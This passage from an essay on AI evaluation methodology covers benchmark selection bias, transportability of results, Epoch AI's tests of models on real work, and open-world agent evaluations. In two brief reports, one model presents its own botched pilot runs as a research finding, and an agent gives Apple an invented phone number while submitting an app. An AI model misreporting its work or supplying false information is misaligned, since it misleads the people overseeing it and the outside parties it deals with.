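| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 4 points |

The middle column gives the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would score 0.5, as would predicting the model's average score for every item. The last column matters more for estimating a full-population score, because a general tendency to predict too high doesn't cancel out across items the way individual errors can.

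The coding developer could rate the 40% of requests that have no automatic checks and predict the assistant's success on each. If the predictions averaged 25%, the estimated overall score would be 0.51 + 0.4 × 0.25, or 61%. If the predictions were four points too high on average, this estimate would be 1.6 points too high.

But the excluded requests may differ from the tested ones more than one benchmark differs from another. Zhou and colleagues attribute the weaker predictions on new benchmarks mainly to gaps in their data, which contain few very hard items and lack many combinations of demands. Most of the benchmarks don't test spatial reasoning or understanding of other people's thoughts, and only about 300 of the 16,108 items test the latter. Benchmark builders tend to leave out these kinds of work, so evaluators most need predictions for them, yet those predictions have the least support.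 On new benchmarks, predictions also worsened more for reasoning models than for other models. The strongest model in the study was OpenAI's o1, so the study does not show that predictions would be as accurate for the much stronger models of late 2026.

### When results carry over to a new population

Weighting and prediction both assume that a system does equally well on tested and untested inputs with the same features. In *External Validity* (2015), Pearl and Bareinboim work out when such an assumption allows researchers to apply an experiment's result to a different population. In one example, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and want to know the treatment's effect in New York, which has a different mix of ages. If age is the only relevant difference between the cities, they can average the effects found at each age in Los Angeles, weighting each by the share of New Yorkers who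 are that age.

For a capability score, the corresponding formula is:

p* = Σ P(success | z) · P*(z)

Here z is a combination of features, P(success | z) is the success rate on tested items with those features, and P*(z) is the share of such items in the new population. In the support example, another company whose requests are half short and half long could expect a score of 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 40%, or 65%.

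That prediction is reliable only if the tested items include every kind of request the second company gets and long requests are equally hard at both companies. The evaluators can check the first condition by looking at the requests, but to check the second they would have to test some of the second company's requests. Without those tests, they need some other reason to believe that long requests are equally hard at both.

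Pearl and Bareinboim also show that adjusting for the wrong feature can create an error. Suppose the researchers didn't record age, so they adjust for language proficiency, which is correlated with age. If New Yorkers differ in proficiency but not in age, the original effect was already correct for New York, and the adjustment makes it wrong. Adjusting for request length could mislead evaluators in the same way. Long requests may be hard at the first company because they describe complicated faults, but easy at the second because its customers like to chat.

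### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Epoch AI has compared benchmark scores with performance on work that its staff do regularly. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks from five areas, such as designing graphics and planning research. Mantell and Stewart (2026) wrote in *The Epoch Brief* that each model had about the same context as a new employee, its own workspace and one attempt per task, with no human help. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the standards that Epoch sets for its employees. Epoch would still have rejected or revised the work on every task, so the 65% is not a success rate.

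*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Again, none of the six met the employee standard, including the two at the top of Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174 on that index, compared with 169 for October's leaders.

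Item selection probably explains some of the difference between high benchmark scores and rejected work. In the October test, the leading models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones. For example, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit too low in a pilot experiment, so 22% of the runs returned nothing, and then presented these failures as a finding about the models. Benchmarks contain mostly clearly defined tasks, partly because a program can grade them. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on the Remote Labor Index, GDPval and APEX-Agents to go with real usefulness, but consider the tasks too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI can do a whole job.

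Other causes could be just as important. Epoch's standard is stricter than most benchmarks', and a stricter standard can lower a score even when the items stay the same. This happened when project maintainers reviewed AI-written fixes for METR. Hong and colleagues note that developers sometimes train models for particular benchmarks. To separate these causes, someone would have to grade ordinary benchmark tasks and open-ended work by the same standard, with the same models and the same number of attempts.

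Epoch's tasks are also not a random sample of its work. The researchers removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing it lowers the models' scores, as other trial-run filters do. If the remaining 11 tasks count equally, restoring the chart task with full marks would raise the leaders' average from 65% to about 68% and change the headline from "no tasks" to "one task in twelve". If Epoch keeps retiring tasks once models can do them, the models could take over much of its work while still failing every task left in the test.

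### Open-world evaluations

Benchmarks can also understate what AI can do, because they leave out work that takes days, costs a lot or involves real websites and people. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) recommend testing agents on a few such tasks and closely reading the records of their work. Humans may step in when something unrelated to the ability under test blocks the agent, such as a CAPTCHA.

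In their own test, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 built a simple breathing-exercise app for the iPhone and got it into Apple's App Store. The agent took about 45 minutes to build and submit the app, and Apple approved it ten days later. People intervened five times, but only once because of the agent's mistake, when it lost track of some login details. The run cost about $1,000. Development and submission cost $25, and most of the rest went to checking whether Apple had replied.

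The published app is evidence that it is possible for an agent to take a simple app through Apple's process with very little help. The app's quality was uneven, and its sound switch did nothing. The agent also gave Apple an invented phone number, which a pass-or-fail score would not have revealed.

The result is weak evidence of how often an agent would succeed. One success in one attempt is compatible, at the 95% level, with a success rate as low as 5%. The researchers had also chosen a simple app and agent software that they thought could handle the job, and had fixed problems in two dry runs. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that a best-case success may not predict a typical attempt, and suggest reporting success per dollar or over many attempts where possible. They also found that accounts of open-world evaluations often come only from the people who ran them, so failures may go unreported.

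So Epoch's results and the iPhone app do not conflict, because an agent may complete a long, messy task under favourable conditions and still fail to meet an employer's standard on most of the work it receives.

### How to word a claim

The following wording rules are a new synthesis, and no standards body has adopted them. They use the coding assistant as an example:

| What the evaluators know | What they can claim |
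|---|---|
| Only the selected score | It completed 85% of the requests tested, all of which came with automatic checks. |
| The selected score and the pass fraction | It completes about 85% of requests with automatic checks. These are 60% of all requests, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 51% to 91%. |
| Also, results on 100 randomly chosen excluded requests | It completes about 59% of all requests (95% confidence interval 55% to 63%). |
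| Instead, predictions for the excluded requests | It would complete an estimated 61% of all requests, if untested requests are as hard as tested ones with the same features. |

Evaluators can state a single rate for the whole target population if they drew their items at random from it, sampled the inputs they had excluded, or used a filter that removed very little. For example, if 98% of inputs passed the filter and the system scored 85% on the selected items, the bounds for the whole population are 83.3% and 85.3%, which is close enough for most purposes. If some kinds of input had no chance of selection, evaluators should name them as untested. To claim that one system is better than another across the whole population, evaluators need results for both systems on the excluded inputs, unless the lead is so large that those results could not reverse it. An existence claim needs no adjustment.

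In all other cases, the evaluators should limit the claim to the selected inputs. Such a claim is accurate, but it helps users only if they can recognise the qualifying inputs beforehand. A programmer can see whether a request comes with automatic checks, so they can use a figure like "85% of requests with automatic checks" to decide when to use the assistant. They can't use "85% of the requests it understands" this way if they can find out what it understood only by checking its work.

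Many cases fall in between. Suppose users have 1,000 requests, of which 600 fit the description, but the distinction is hard to judge. They correctly pick out 540 of the 600 and mistakenly include 100 of the other 400. If these errors are unrelated to difficulty, the assistant will complete 85% of the 540 and 20% of the 100. That is 479 out of 640, or 75%, compared with 59% if users could not tell the requests apart. Evaluators who want to publish the 85% should therefore also test how well users can apply the description.
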